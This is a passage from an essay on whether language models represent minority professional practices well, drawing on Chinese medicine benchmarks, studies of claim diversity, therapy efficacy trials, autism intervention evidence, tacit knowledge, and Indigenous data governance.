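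In *TCMQA*, Huang, Lin and Lin (2026) tested 29 models from nine families on 38,279 multiple-choice questions from practice papers and past licensing exams. They also had 101 licensed practitioners answer about 150 questions each. Three practitioners answered each of 4,801 questions, and their majority vote was right on 64.9%. The table gives some of the scores. Each question has five options, so guessing would score about 20% on questions with a single right answer.

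| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | All questions | Questions practitioners also answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | Google | 0.3 | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | Allen Institute for AI | 13.7 | 26.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Google | 12.2 | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Google | 8.0 | 44.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Alibaba | 1.5 | 60.8% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba | 7.6 | 75.0% | 86.7% |
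| Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba | 14.8 | 78.0% | 86.4% |
| Practitioners' majority vote | | | | 64.9% |

Qwen2-1.5B beat Gemma-3-12B by 21 points with an eighth of the parameters. All nine models that did better than the practitioners' vote were Qwen models. Size helped within each family, but much less without the right text. OLMo gained only about five points between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters.

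Huang and colleagues conclude that training text matters far more than model size. They are probably right, but they inferred this from the scores without inspecting the training text. Qwen models may just be better at Chinese. Giving the same models an accountancy exam in Chinese would help separate knowledge of the medicine from knowledge of the language.

A more serious worry is that the models had seen the questions before. Some came from an archive of web material that Alibaba could also have collected. On the 616 questions that all three practitioners got wrong, Qwen2-7B scored 87.3%, slightly higher than its average on the shared questions. A model that reasoned as practitioners do should have scored lower on them. Memorized answers would explain why it didn't, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the weak models' scores didn't vary with difficulty either. Gemma-3-12B scored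 about 40% whether practitioners rated a question easy or hard.

The comparison with practitioners has other weaknesses. The practitioners spent a median of 23.5 seconds on each question, so they may not have tried very hard. A Qwen model converted the exam papers into the test's format, which might have favoured other Qwen models in ways that are hard to check.

All 29 models are small by current standards, and size seems to make up for some of the missing coverage. *TCM-5CEval* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models, most of them much larger, on textbook questions. On core knowledge, GPT-5 scored 0.750 out of 1, about the same as a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. On the classical texts, GPT-5 scored 0.519, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.731. The gap closes for textbook knowledge but stays open for ancient literature, roughly as the shortage view predicts.

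### What an exam score shows about practice

Unlike a patient, an exam question specifies which system to use and includes the right answer among the options. Much of the skill in Chinese medicine lies in pattern differentiation, which means working out a patient's overall pattern from the symptoms, tongue and pulse together, and choosing the treatment to fit. In TCMQA, practitioners scored highest on these questions, at 73.0%, and the best model beat them by about 15 points. On regulations, which people mostly have to memorize, practitioners scored 50.9% and the model beat them by 37 points.

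*TCM-5CEval* also checks whether models understand the answers they choose. It presents each question's options in five different orders and gives credit only if the model is right every time. Under this rule, DeepSeek-R1's score on acupuncture, massage and similar treatments fell from 0.787 to 0.470. Any model that sometimes guesses will lose marks this way, but a drop of that size means that many correct answers depended on the order of the options.

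Real cases are a better test than exam questions. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, gave 60 outpatient records to sixteen models. Sixty physicians diagnosed six cases each, and five senior specialists scored all the reports without knowing who or what had written them. Among the general-purpose models, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.67 points above the physicians on a five-point scale and beat them in 58 of the 60 cases. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 were close behind, so models from Western developers can evidently do more with Chinese medicine than recall exam answers.

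However, the models' prescriptions tended to contain more ingredients and larger total doses than the physicians' did. Some included expensive herbs or parts of protected animals such as pangolins. Xie and colleagues observed that the models' diagnoses often read like separate judgements about each symptom, where a physician would have looked for one pattern. This looks a lot like fallback, but they do not report how often it happened, and the same specialists scored the leading models at least as highly as the physicians on pattern differentiation.

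A low exam score is therefore more informative than a high one. A model that cannot pick the right herb from five options is unlikely to prescribe well, but a model may pick correctly and still reason symptom by symptom.

### Whether models narrow the range of claims

Mollema predicts that rarer concepts will fall out of use as people turn to models. This resembles what Peterson calls knowledge collapse, a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. Such a narrowing would make any shortage of text worse over time, since people would write less about ideas they no longer came across.

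Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied models' claims are. They prompted 27 models on 155 topics, using 200 kinds of request, such as "write me an essay about" the topic. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

They then calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity of each set of claims, a measure that ecologists use for species. It gives the number of equally common claims that would be as diverse as the actual mixture. If pᵢ is the share of claim i, the formula is

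D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Suppose a model's answers about depression use a cognitive framing 90% of the time and narrative and psychodynamic framings 5% of the time each. The sum comes to about 0.39, and e to the power of 0.39 is about 1.5. The model uses three framings, but they are only as diverse as one and a half equally common ones. Three framings used a third of the time each would score 3. The measure ignores which framing is most common, so a model that used the narrative framing 90% of the time and the other two 5% each would also score 1.5.

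Diversity has risen in every family of models except Qwen over the past three years, which is evidence against collapse so far. But models are still less diverse than web search results. The most diverse model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 on this measure, against 3,110 for the top pages of a Google search, and Wright and colleagues used at most 40 pages per topic. Retrieval made models considerably more diverse, though it helped more with topics about some countries, including the United States, than others. The gains were larger where the retrieved pages were more varied.

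Wright and colleagues found that larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, while Li found that larger models recall more rare facts. These findings can both be true because Li asked directly for particular facts, whereas Wright and colleagues asked open questions and recorded the claims in the answers. A larger model may give more information about narrative therapy when asked about it directly, yet mention it less often in answers to open questions.

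Wright and colleagues included only topics with a reasonably good English Wikipedia article, so their results do not cover the most obscure subjects. Their measure of diversity also counts a false claim as much as a true one. They compared models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local-language articles significantly more for none. This is their most worrying result for marginalized professions, though it is not very surprising, since the questions were in English. It suggests that writing more in Tibetan might do little for someone who asks about Tibetan medicine in English.

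Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, simulated a future in which models learn from one another's writing. They trained small models on text from Wikipedia and then retrained them on their own output ten times. A single model did best at first but soon deteriorated. Over all ten rounds, four models trained on separate portions of the text did best on average.

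This offers some support for having separate models for separate communities. But Hodel and West divided the text at random and measured how well the models predicted ordinary Wikipedia text, so they did not show that a minority's ideas survive.

### Text that the model has but does not use

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the shortage view comes from comparing models before and after post-training. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked eight families of models for the best or most promising solutions to climate change, 50 times for each of 64 wordings. Models with only pretraining mentioned social and economic change fairly often. After post-training, they mentioned it much less and renewable energy far more. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high in the larger post-trained models as in the smaller pretrained ones. Post-training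 also made models less likely to mention reforming how landlords operate when asked about poverty and homelessness.

The pretrained models could produce these ideas, so the text cannot have been missing. Part of the change may be due to length, since post-trained models give shorter answers with less room for a range of ideas. The prompts were also requests for a best solution, never for a particular school of thought. The study is therefore better evidence about why a model might leave out narrative therapy by default than about why it would fail to practise it on request. Still, if post-training can remove ideas a model has already learned, adding text to pretraining will not always bring them back.

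### What the remedies need from an approach with little text

Collecting a larger sample of the web would probably do little to improve how models represent a rare approach. Kandpal and colleagues found that large training collections tend to contain the same facts in similar proportions, so an approach that is rare in one will probably be rare in the others. BLOOM's accuracy on trivia questions rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. If professional knowledge behaves like trivia, an approach with ten good documents would need a hundred to gain about ten points and a thousand to gain another ten.

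The added documents would also have to be the right kind. Another hundred web pages explaining that "the person is not the problem" would reinforce vocabulary that models already have. The scarce material is transcripts with notes on why the therapist asked one question rather than another. These take time to prepare, and clients would have to consent to their use. Only the companies that train large models can add the transcripts to pretraining, and a small professional association has no obvious way to make those companies do so.

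Fine-tuning an existing model on specialized examples needs much less text, and a university or clinic could do it. The results in Chinese medicine are mixed. Xie and colleagues tested four specialized models, and three did far worse than the physicians. One of them, BianCang, diagnosed the same lung disease in 42 of the 60 cases, including those of a patient with kidney disease and another with breast cancer. The fourth, BenCao, which Xie and colleagues built from GPT-4o, did better than GPT-4o but worse than the best general-purpose models. Good examples seem to help most when the underlying model is already strong.

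Experienced narrative therapists would have to write or correct the examples. Developers have used models to write examples for cognitive therapy, but a model that falls back on cognitive therapy when asked for narrative therapy will also do so in the dialogues it writes, and fine-tuning on them would train a model to make the same mistake.

Retrieval needs the least text, since it can work with a single good manual. It is the standard recommendation for rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the need for relevant training text, as long as the search found the right document.

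Finding relevant text may be difficult in therapy. A search for passages similar to "I didn't get the job; I'm a loser" in a general library will mostly return cognitive therapy, for the same reason that the model itself mostly recalls cognitive therapy. The collection should therefore contain only narrative therapy sources, or the software should search those first. Even then, a transcript of somebody else's session only shows how a therapist once handled a similar moment, unlike a passage that gives Dante's birthplace, which answers the question of where he was born.

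For a school that has written little down, the most useful first step is probably to record a few dozen sessions, with the clients' consent, and have experienced practitioners explain their choices. This material could be used for retrieval now and for fine-tuning later. Researchers could also use it to test the shortage view directly, by checking whether a model's third question improves along with its definitions. Practitioners may be unable to put some of what they know into words. The work would also be expensive, and funders would reasonably want to know whether the approach helps the people who use it.

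## The view that models should follow the weight of evidence

A model could have enough text about narrative therapy and still give better advice by recommending something else. Approaches often become dominant because they did well in tests, so a model that recommends them more often may be doing what a careful doctor would do. On this view, it is a mistake to call this tendency a failure before asking which treatment helps people more.

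### Why the dominant approach is often the right answer

Someone who asks a chatbot how to treat depression may act on the reply. They usually can't check it, and no clinician is there to catch a mistake. If the model overstates the benefits of a weak treatment, that person could stay ill for months longer.

Some minority treatments have also failed fair tests. In facilitated communication, a trained helper steadies the hand or arm of a non-speaking person, who is often autistic, while that person types. When researchers showed the helper and the typist different pictures, the typed words matched the helper's picture. The helpers were writing the messages, usually without realising it, and some of the messages accused parents of abuse. Like narrative therapy for depression, facilitated communication has trained practitioners, a method and low standing. But a model should not present it as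 one reasonable option among several to a parent who asks how to help a non-speaking child communicate.

False balance means giving similar space to positions with very unequal evidence, so that readers think the experts are split. In *Position*, a proposal for models that serve many perspectives, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a model designed to give every reasonable answer could do this. They suggest stating how much support each answer has.

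Their definition of "reasonable" is too loose for medicine, though, because only the evidence should count for a patient. An answer qualifies if there is suggestive evidence for it or if large numbers of people agree with it, so a popular treatment with no evidence would pass.

### Describing, reasoning within and recommending

A user can ask a model to describe a therapeutic approach ("What do narrative therapists think about feeling like a failure?"), to reason within it ("Reply to me as a narrative therapist would"), or to recommend one ("I feel like a failure, so what kind of therapy should I try?").

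Evidence of efficacy is relevant to what a model recommends, because the user wants to know what will help, but it cannot make a description of a practice more accurate. If narrative therapy did badly in a trial tomorrow, narrative therapists would still ask when Failure had less of a hold on the client. Likewise, a historian explaining why eighteenth-century doctors bled patients with fevers would misrepresent their reasoning if she said they were worried about bacteria.

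Patients also need accurate descriptions to use the evidence. A trial result for psychodynamic therapy is of little use to someone who has read a description of cognitive therapy mislabeled as psychodynamic.

Reasoning within an approach is a harder case, because a model that imitates a therapist may also be treating the user. A narrative therapist's dialogue poses no danger to a novelist who wants it for a book, but it might harm a depressed man who is looking for help. A defender of the evidence view could argue that the model helps him by slipping in a cognitive therapist's question.

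The trials do not support this. They tested whole treatments that therapists delivered from manuals, usually over ten or more sessions. A narrative conversation with one of Beck's questions inserted is neither treatment, and nobody knows whether it helps. The man also doesn't know that the model has made a substitution, so he can't object to it or look elsewhere. Evidence that narrative therapy is a bad idea for him can justify a warning or a refusal from the model, but not a substitution he isn't told about.

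### Cognitive and psychodynamic therapy

Psychodynamic therapy is a good test of how far evidence favours the dominant approach, since it descends from the school that cognitive therapy displaced. Steinert, Munder and colleagues (2017) pooled 23 randomized trials with 2,751 patients in *Psychodynamic Therapy*. Twenty-one compared psychodynamic therapy with a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and two with antidepressants. Researchers tend to get results that favour their own school, so the team included supporters of both psychodynamic therapy and CBT.

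Most trials look for a difference between treatments, and a trial that finds none may simply have had too few patients. Steinert and colleagues instead tested for equivalence, meaning that any difference is too small to matter. They measured the difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two groups' average outcomes divided by the spread of patients' scores. Before the analysis they decided that a gap of less than 0.25 in either direction would count as equivalent. They then calculated a 90% confidence interval,

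g ± 1.645 × SE,

where SE is the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in g. To pass, the whole interval had to lie between −0.25 and 0.25.

At the end of treatment, g for patients' main symptoms was −0.153, with an interval from −0.227 to −0.079. Psychodynamic therapy passed the test, but the negative sign means it did slightly worse than the comparison group, and the interval does not include zero. If scores follow a bell curve, a random patient from the comparison group would have done better than a random psychodynamic patient about 54% of the time. At the last follow-up, the gap had shrunk to −0.049, and the interval included zero.

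The finding of equivalence depends on the margin chosen. Steinert and colleagues used 0.25, which is strict by the standards of their field, where earlier proposals began at 0.24. When they adjusted for trials that may have gone unpublished, the lower end of the interval moved to −0.246, which is within a margin of 0.25 but outside one of 0.24. A letter to the same journal, *Equivalence of Psychodynamic Therapy to Other Established Treatments* (2017), called the supporting evidence limited.

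Later reviews of depression treatment also find small differences. *Cognitive behavior therapy vs. control conditions, other psychotherapies, pharmacotherapies and combined treatment* (2023) covers 409 trials. CBT beat other psychotherapies by an effect size of only 0.06, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in most of the checks. Smith and Hewitt (2024), in *The equivalence of psychodynamic therapy and cognitive behavioral therapy for depressive disorders*, found nine trials that compared the two therapies directly. Symptoms were equivalent at the end of treatment, but the follow-up data established neither equivalence nor a difference. A dissertation on the same nine trials, *The equivalence and relative efficacy of psychodynamic psychotherapy and cognitive behavioural therapy*, found no significant difference in how many patients improved, got worse or dropped out.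 It concludes that patient preference should guide the choice.

A model would therefore be wrong, by the evidence view's own standard, to tell a depressed patient that CBT is clearly better than psychodynamic therapy. CBT's advantage is that it has been studied in more trials. One analysis of 331 trials of therapies for depression included 211 that examined CBT and 21 that examined psychodynamic therapy, according to *Comparative effectiveness of short-term psychodynamic psychotherapy and cognitive behavioral therapy*. Having more trials makes us surer that CBT helps, but doesn't mean it is more effective. A cautious patient might still reasonably prefer the treatment we know more about, and a model can say so.

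Models could also go wrong by ranking therapies on their headline results, which can depend on what the comparison group received. Cuijpers, Harrer and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults*, found that CBT's measured benefit was large in trials that left the comparison group on a waiting list and more modest in trials that gave them usual care.

None of these results transfers to narrative therapy. Psychodynamic therapy gained acceptance through trials of psychodynamic therapy, and those trials are not evidence for other minority schools.

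### Early support for autistic children

In the United States, the most commonly recommended support for young autistic children is early intensive behavioral intervention, in which adults teach skills through prompts and rewards, typically for 20 to 40 hours a week. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines, found enough evidence for only two programmes. Both are much less intensive and work on communication during natural interactions. A model trained mostly on American text could easily present common American practice as the weight of evidence.

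Project AIM is a series of reviews that pool controlled studies of support for autistic children under eight. In the first, Sandbank, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues (2019) found benefits from several approaches when they included every study. When they kept only randomized trials with no risk of detection bias, no approach had a significant effect on any outcome. Detection bias arises when the person measuring a child's progress knows whether the child received the intervention.

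The evidence then roughly doubled in four years. Sandbank, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues (2023) updated the analysis in *Autism intervention meta-analysis of early childhood studies (Project AIM)*, pooling 252 studies with 13,304 participants. The table gives the significant effects for three approaches, again as Hedges' g. Developmental approaches follow the child's lead in play and everyday interaction. Naturalistic approaches combine this with behavioral techniques.

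| Outcomes counted | Behavioral | Developmental | Naturalistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes in randomized trials | 0.58 on social, emotional or challenging behavior | 0.28 on social communication | 0.16 to 0.38 on five kinds of outcome |
| Without caregiver or teacher reports | None | 0.31 on social communication | 0.36 on social communication, 0.44 on diagnostic measures |
| Without high risk of detection bias | Too few to estimate | Too few to estimate | 0.30 on diagnostic measures |

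The behavioral result came mainly from parents and teachers who knew which children had received the intervention. People who have given 30 hours a week to a programme may well see progress that a stranger would not. But stricter standards leave fewer studies, which makes a real effect harder to detect, and Sandbank and colleagues note that the estimates often stayed about the same size. The bottom row has blanks because there are too few good trials, not because behavioral intervention has been shown to fail.

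The records of harm are worse. Of the 289 reports in the update, only 10% mentioned adverse events, meaning anything bad that happened during or after the intervention, whatever the cause. According to *Maximizing the Quality and Reporting Standards of Autism Intervention Science*, only eight reports described how researchers had looked for them. None mentioned lasting deterioration or a plan to check for it. Among the studies that mentioned adverse events, 76% of those that described no monitoring procedure reported that none had occurred, compared with 50% of those that described one. Researchers seem to find more problems when they look for them. Sandbank and colleagues conclude that nobody can weigh the benefits of these interventions against their risks.

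This changes the argument from reliance, because overstating the evidence for the dominant approach is as inaccurate as overstating it for a minority one. In a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2023), Sandbank describes families who stay with an intervention that isn't working because someone told them it is "supported by incontrovertible evidence", and who then blame themselves. A chatbot that calls intensive behavioral intervention the proven choice could lead many parents to do the same.

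### Who chooses what to test

Critics of the evidence view argue that the dominant frame has already shaped the evidence, because CBT's large lead in trials reflects decisions about what to study. *The Evolution of Meta-Analysis in Psychotherapy Research* (2017), an editorial on Steinert's review, reports that studies of psychodynamic therapies are fewer but no worse in quality, and partly attributes the therapies' growing marginalization to the lack of research. That marginalization can then discourage further research, which reinforces it.

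The people who run trials may also have a stake in the results, for example when they test programmes they invented or sell. About 70% of 150 reports on early autism interventions appeared to involve at least one conflict of interest, but only 6% disclosed them fully, according to ACAMH's *Conflicts of interest are under-reported in autism early intervention research*.

The choice of outcomes matters even more. The bottom row of the autism table shows an effect only on diagnostic measures, which score how autistic a child appears. Sandbank and colleagues point out that counting a lower score as success implies that the aim is to make a child "less autistic". The measures also include neutral or even useful traits, such as intense special interests. A neurodiversity-affirming practitioner would not accept that result as a benefit. Few interventions address sleep or eating difficulties, which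 autistic people often regard as impairments.

Psychotherapy has a milder version of the problem. Steinert and colleagues measured symptoms as their main outcome, which suits a therapy designed to reduce symptoms. Arora's client in New Delhi came to see her choices as a way of refusing shame, but a depression questionnaire might not record that change.

The critics are right about all of this, but explaining why nobody tested an approach does not show that it works. Music therapy and sensory integration therapy, which exposes children to structured sensory experiences, also had too few controlled studies for Project AIM to estimate their effects. Some of these untested approaches may be excellent and others useless. Their harms are no better recorded than those of other approaches, and a kind philosophy doesn't guarantee that a method is safe.

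Psychodynamic therapy also shows that a school of therapy can do well on measures its rivals accept. Where the measures are inadequate, practitioners can propose better ones. A trial of neurodiversity-affirming support could measure children's sleep, anxiety and ability to make themselves understood, with assessors who don't know which support each child received. Until someone runs such a trial, a model asked for a recommendation should say that the affirming approach is largely untested on these outcomes and that the evidence for its main rival is weak.

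A recommendation also depends on what the family wants. Sandbank and colleagues draw on an Australian framework under which support should be plausible, practical, desirable to the child and family, and defensible. Whether it is defensible depends partly on whether the child will later look back on it favourably. Trials can provide only part of the evidence needed to judge support by these criteria.

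### When a model should give the dominant view unasked

Most requests to describe an approach or reason within it need no commentary on efficacy. A student who asks what a narrative therapist would say next does not need a paragraph about CBT. A model that always adds one, but never adds a paragraph about narrative therapy to its answers on CBT, treats CBT as normal and narrative therapy as suspect.

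A model should speak up when serious harm is possible, the evidence for the danger is strong, and the user may act on the answer. Suppose the man in the narrative conversation writes that Failure has told him everyone would be better off without him. The model should stop asking about Failure's influence, ask directly whether he is thinking of killing himself, and tell him how to get immediate help. A competent narrative therapist would also put his safety first.

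Dangerous remedies meet the same conditions. Some Tibetan pills contain processed mercury, which practitioners believe their methods make safe. A faithful description has to include that belief, because it is part of how practitioners understand the medicine to work. If the user might take the pills, the model should add, in its own voice, that mercury compounds can be poisonous and that a traditional process does not guarantee safety. It should not attribute the toxicologist's warning to the Tibetan physician, since the user would then misunderstand both.

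Giving up an effective treatment can be as dangerous as taking a harmful one. Someone with type 1 diabetes who asks for a herbal formula to replace insulin needs to hear that stopping insulin can kill them, however the question is phrased. Much less is at stake when a person with mild depression prefers narrative therapy to CBT, so the model can answer their questions about narrative therapy and wait to give the evidence until they ask which to choose.

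The same rule applies to dominant approaches. Sandbank and colleagues advise physicians to tell families to watch for distress when a child starts any intervention, because nobody can assume these programs are harmless. A parent who asks a model to plan 30 hours a week of behavioral intervention should get that warning without asking for it.

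## The view that practitioners and communities must hold the knowledge themselves

Collecting more transcripts, as the shortage view recommends, will help only if transcripts contain what practitioners know and practitioners are willing to share them. Some people doubt that anyone can write the skill down. Others think the knowledge belongs to a community, which has the right to refuse to share it.

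People often argue both that a skill cannot be written down and that copying documents about it takes something from the community. Neither argument depends on the other, and the two are hard to reconcile. If nobody can write a skill down, a company that copies every document about it has not taken the skill. A community that fears such copying must think the documents contain something worth taking.

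### Skills that practitioners cannot put into words

Tacit knowledge is what people know but cannot say. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example of a cyclist who keeps her balance but cannot explain how. She relies on many small movements while attending only to the ride as a whole. If she concentrated entirely on the separate movements, she could no longer coordinate them.

Polanyi applied this to medicine. He thought a textbook's list of symptoms was useless to students who had not learned to apply it at the bedside by practising under a teacher. Narrative therapy is probably similar. A trainee could memorise Roth and Epston's sequence of questions in an afternoon, but she would need a supervisor to tell her when she had asked one too soon.

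Polanyi admits that people can put part of a skill into words by studying it closely. But no list of movements is complete, and every instruction leaves the pupil to discover something the teacher could not say.

This is a good argument against relying on manuals alone, but a weaker one about language models. It concerns what a teacher can say, and a learner may pick up more than that from examples, which is mostly how models learn. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge, but it uses the philosopher Martin Davies's sense of the term, which concerns the structure that causes a system's behaviour and is quite different from bedside skill.

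A harder obstacle is that some of what practitioners respond to never appears in text. A Tibetan physician feels a patient's pulse with her fingertips, and case notes don't contain that sensation. A therapy transcript omits tone of voice, though it does include the questions.

### Talking about a practice and doing it

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. He never became a physicist, but he learned to talk physics with them, and in 2000 he argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether the team understood noise well enough to build its full-size detectors. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call fluency in a field's language, gained through long conversation with its practitioners, interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work itself.

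Collins and Evans conjecture that someone with only interactional expertise could, in principle, match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. One such test is the imitation game, in which a member of a group questions people and tries to spot the one pretending to belong. Collins and Evans tried the game with blind people, expecting to find the limit of their conjecture, and were surprised not to.

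Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that a model can't gain interactional expertise from training on text, because learning from the internet is not the same as being socialised into a group. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, illustrate what a reader of texts can miss. Early builders of one type of laser who worked from circuit diagrams put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed because the connecting lead was too long. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group would copy its habit of mounting the capacitor just above the electrode, whether or not they knew why it mattered, and the explanation appeared in print only later.

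Collins and Thorne accept that people eventually write down much knowledge of this kind, while new unwritten knowledge keeps emerging. A model therefore lags behind practitioners but can learn much of what they know once it is written down. The delay may be longer for a marginalized approach because fewer people write about it.

Talk and practice are also harder to separate in therapy than in physics. A physicist can't build a detector by talking about it, but a narrative therapist does her work by talking. A model that could pass any test of language, including a conversation with a client, could conduct much of a session by text and so would have a good deal of contributory expertise. Talk and practice remain distinct in Tibetan medicine, where someone has to take the pulse, and in autism support, where someone has to notice a child's distress across a noisy classroom.

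A model that keeps a profession's vocabulary without its reasoning lacks even interactional expertise. Collins and Evans take language to be "far more than words and grammar", and they think an interactional expert can make technical judgements as well as a practitioner can. A narrative therapist would notice the missing reasoning in the third sentence of the earlier answer about Failure. A client is less likely to notice it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that people detect a model's errors by drawing on their own tacit knowledge of the subject, and someone looking for a narrative therapist usually has none.

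### What a model can learn from recorded practice

Manuals, case notes and transcripts record much of a practice, and they may reveal more than the practitioners could explain. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in maths tutoring for young children in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and developed a three-step method for responding to a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues instead gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking.

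GPT-4o then replied to mistakes in 122 new conversations, using either its own guidance or the three-step method. The replies that used its own guidance scored about 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale. This guidance also helped novices. Novices with no guidance (each novice group had about 90 people) scored 0.84 points below experts. The gap was 0.43 with the three-step method and disappeared with the model's guidance, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that these novices matched the experts. Guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did no better than the three-step method.

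The experts' recorded replies evidently contained something useful that the experts had left out of their explanations, but it is less clear how useful it was. GPT-4o wrote the guidance and the replies, and also scored the replies. It rated the best-guided ones above those of real experts, which may partly reflect a bias towards its own style. Cho and colleagues found consistent results with other scoring models, but the clearest improvement was in how caring the replies were, and the gain in usefulness was only marginally significant. Replying once to a single mistake is also much simpler than working with a client for an hour.

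Even so, the claim that no model could learn a practice that consists mostly of talk is too strong. The model did need recordings of the experts' conversations, and for a marginalized approach only the practitioners and their clients can supply such recordings.

### Objections to a model that makes no mistakes

If a developer trained a model on several hundred recordings of narrative therapy and it practised the therapy perfectly, the therapists could still object that nobody had asked them. Their clients would have a stronger objection, because they had talked about their failures in private, and consent to let trainees hear a recording does not cover using it to train a model.

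Practitioners might also worry that the model would reduce a changing practice to one version. Arora applied White's ideas to a young woman's sex work in New Delhi, and another therapist might have applied them differently. If a model gives millions of people the same version, trainees may treat it as the only correct one. Collins and Evans suspect that a person's command of a practice's language will atrophy or become distorted without contact with people who do the practice. A model has such contact only if its developer keeps arranging it.

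People who can have a narrative conversation with a chatbot may never look for a therapist. New therapists would then have fewer clients to learn with, and the practice could shrink even as descriptions of it improved. But a good answer from a chatbot might also send people to therapists they would not otherwise have heard of. A clinic could check this fairly easily by asking new clients how they found it.

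### The CARE principles for Indigenous data

Indigenous peoples have the best-developed account of who should have authority over a community's knowledge. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, describe principles that Indigenous academics, practitioners and their allies began drafting at a workshop in Botswana in 2018. They drew on rules that First Nations in Canada had created in the 1990s, known as OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. Existing principles for open data ask whether others can find and reuse the data. The CARE principles ask who benefits and who decides:

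- Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should gain from the data, for example by using it to plan and evaluate their own services.
- Authority to control means that communities decide how to govern their data, and take an active part in decisions about data that others hold.
- Responsibility means that people who work with the data must build respectful relationships with the community and help it develop its own ability to use data.
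- Ethics means that Indigenous peoples themselves assess the benefits, harms and possible future uses, according to their own values.

"Data" here includes oral histories and traditional knowledge, as well as records that governments and researchers made about Indigenous people. A developer who consulted a community but built the model after the community refused would violate the principle of authority to control, however accurate the model was.

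The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* page describes this emphasis as relevant beyond Indigenous data, and *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) recommends both CARE and OCAP as models for disability technology. But the principles do not automatically apply to a profession. Carroll and colleagues base them on the right of peoples to govern themselves, which the United Nations affirmed in 2007, and a school of therapy is not a people. White and Epston published their method for other therapists to use, so narrative therapists seem to have little basis for stopping a model from describing it. The principles fit Tibetan medicine better. In neurodiversity-affirming practice, autistic people have a better claim to authority than the professionals who support them.

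### Who decided what in two recent projects

In *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) built software that finds and organises passages about Indigenous knowledge in research on the Canadian Arctic. They intend the results to support a chatbot later. Inuit partners helped create the software's nine categories, starting at a workshop on muskoxen in Nunavut in January 2024. The partners also defined terms in their own way and set priorities, such as crediting an Elder who develops a new word in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered Inuit dialect.

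The software then searched 417 public documents, about 31,000 pages. One expert reviewed a fifth of the names and terms that one method had extracted, accepting 94.87% of those reviewed. Two professors and a PhD student reviewed 105 of more than 6,500 matching passages. They judged that 68 were in the right category and 82 would be useful to the community.

All four reviewers work closely with Indigenous communities, but the community could have said for itself what it finds useful. So far, Inuit partners have helped choose the categories but have not helped judge whether the software applied them correctly. Azin and colleagues plan to have community members check the results next. Authority to control also seems to require a way for Inuit partners to have a passage removed, but the paper doesn't describe one.

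*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) is a conceptual paper about Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan. Chang is clear that its proposals are untested. Nobody validated a system, and no Hakka community made any decisions. The paper is still useful as a list of decisions that a community would need to control, including whether anyone may collect its data, which uses are acceptable, which errors matter and whether others may reuse the results. Chang would judge a project by whether the community's corrections change what the system later does, a stage IKTRACE has not reached. This test is more informative than counting consultation meetings.

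Chang also warns that communities disagree among themselves, and that recognised experts or speakers of dominant varieties may have most of the influence. A professional association could similarly leave its own minorities with little influence by approving one teacher's version of narrative therapy.

### What refusing to supply data achieves and costs

Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand set up Te Hiku Media, a charitable media organisation, more than 30 years ago to revive their language (Kukutai, 2024). According to Azin and colleagues, Te Hiku rejected companies' offers to buy its recordings and wrote a licence to govern the use of its language data. The Pulitzer Center reports that it also bought a powerful computer at half price to train its own models. By 2022 it had built speech recognition, speech synthesis and a tool that corrects pronunciation in real time (Mahelona, 2022,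 *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*). Because Te Hiku refused to sell its recordings, it could decide what to build with them. It also had $15 million in funding, which few schools of therapy could hope to get.

Refusal did not keep the Māori language out of other companies' models. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained its speech system Whisper on 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web. *AI Reflections* (UBC Indigenous Initiatives, 2025) points out that researchers, governments and churches collected large amounts of Indigenous data without consent, and that much of it is now public and easy to scrape. Communities can demand deletion, as the Algonquian Dictionaries Project did when someone improperly extracted its data. But deleting a file from a repository does not remove its influence from a model already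 trained on it.

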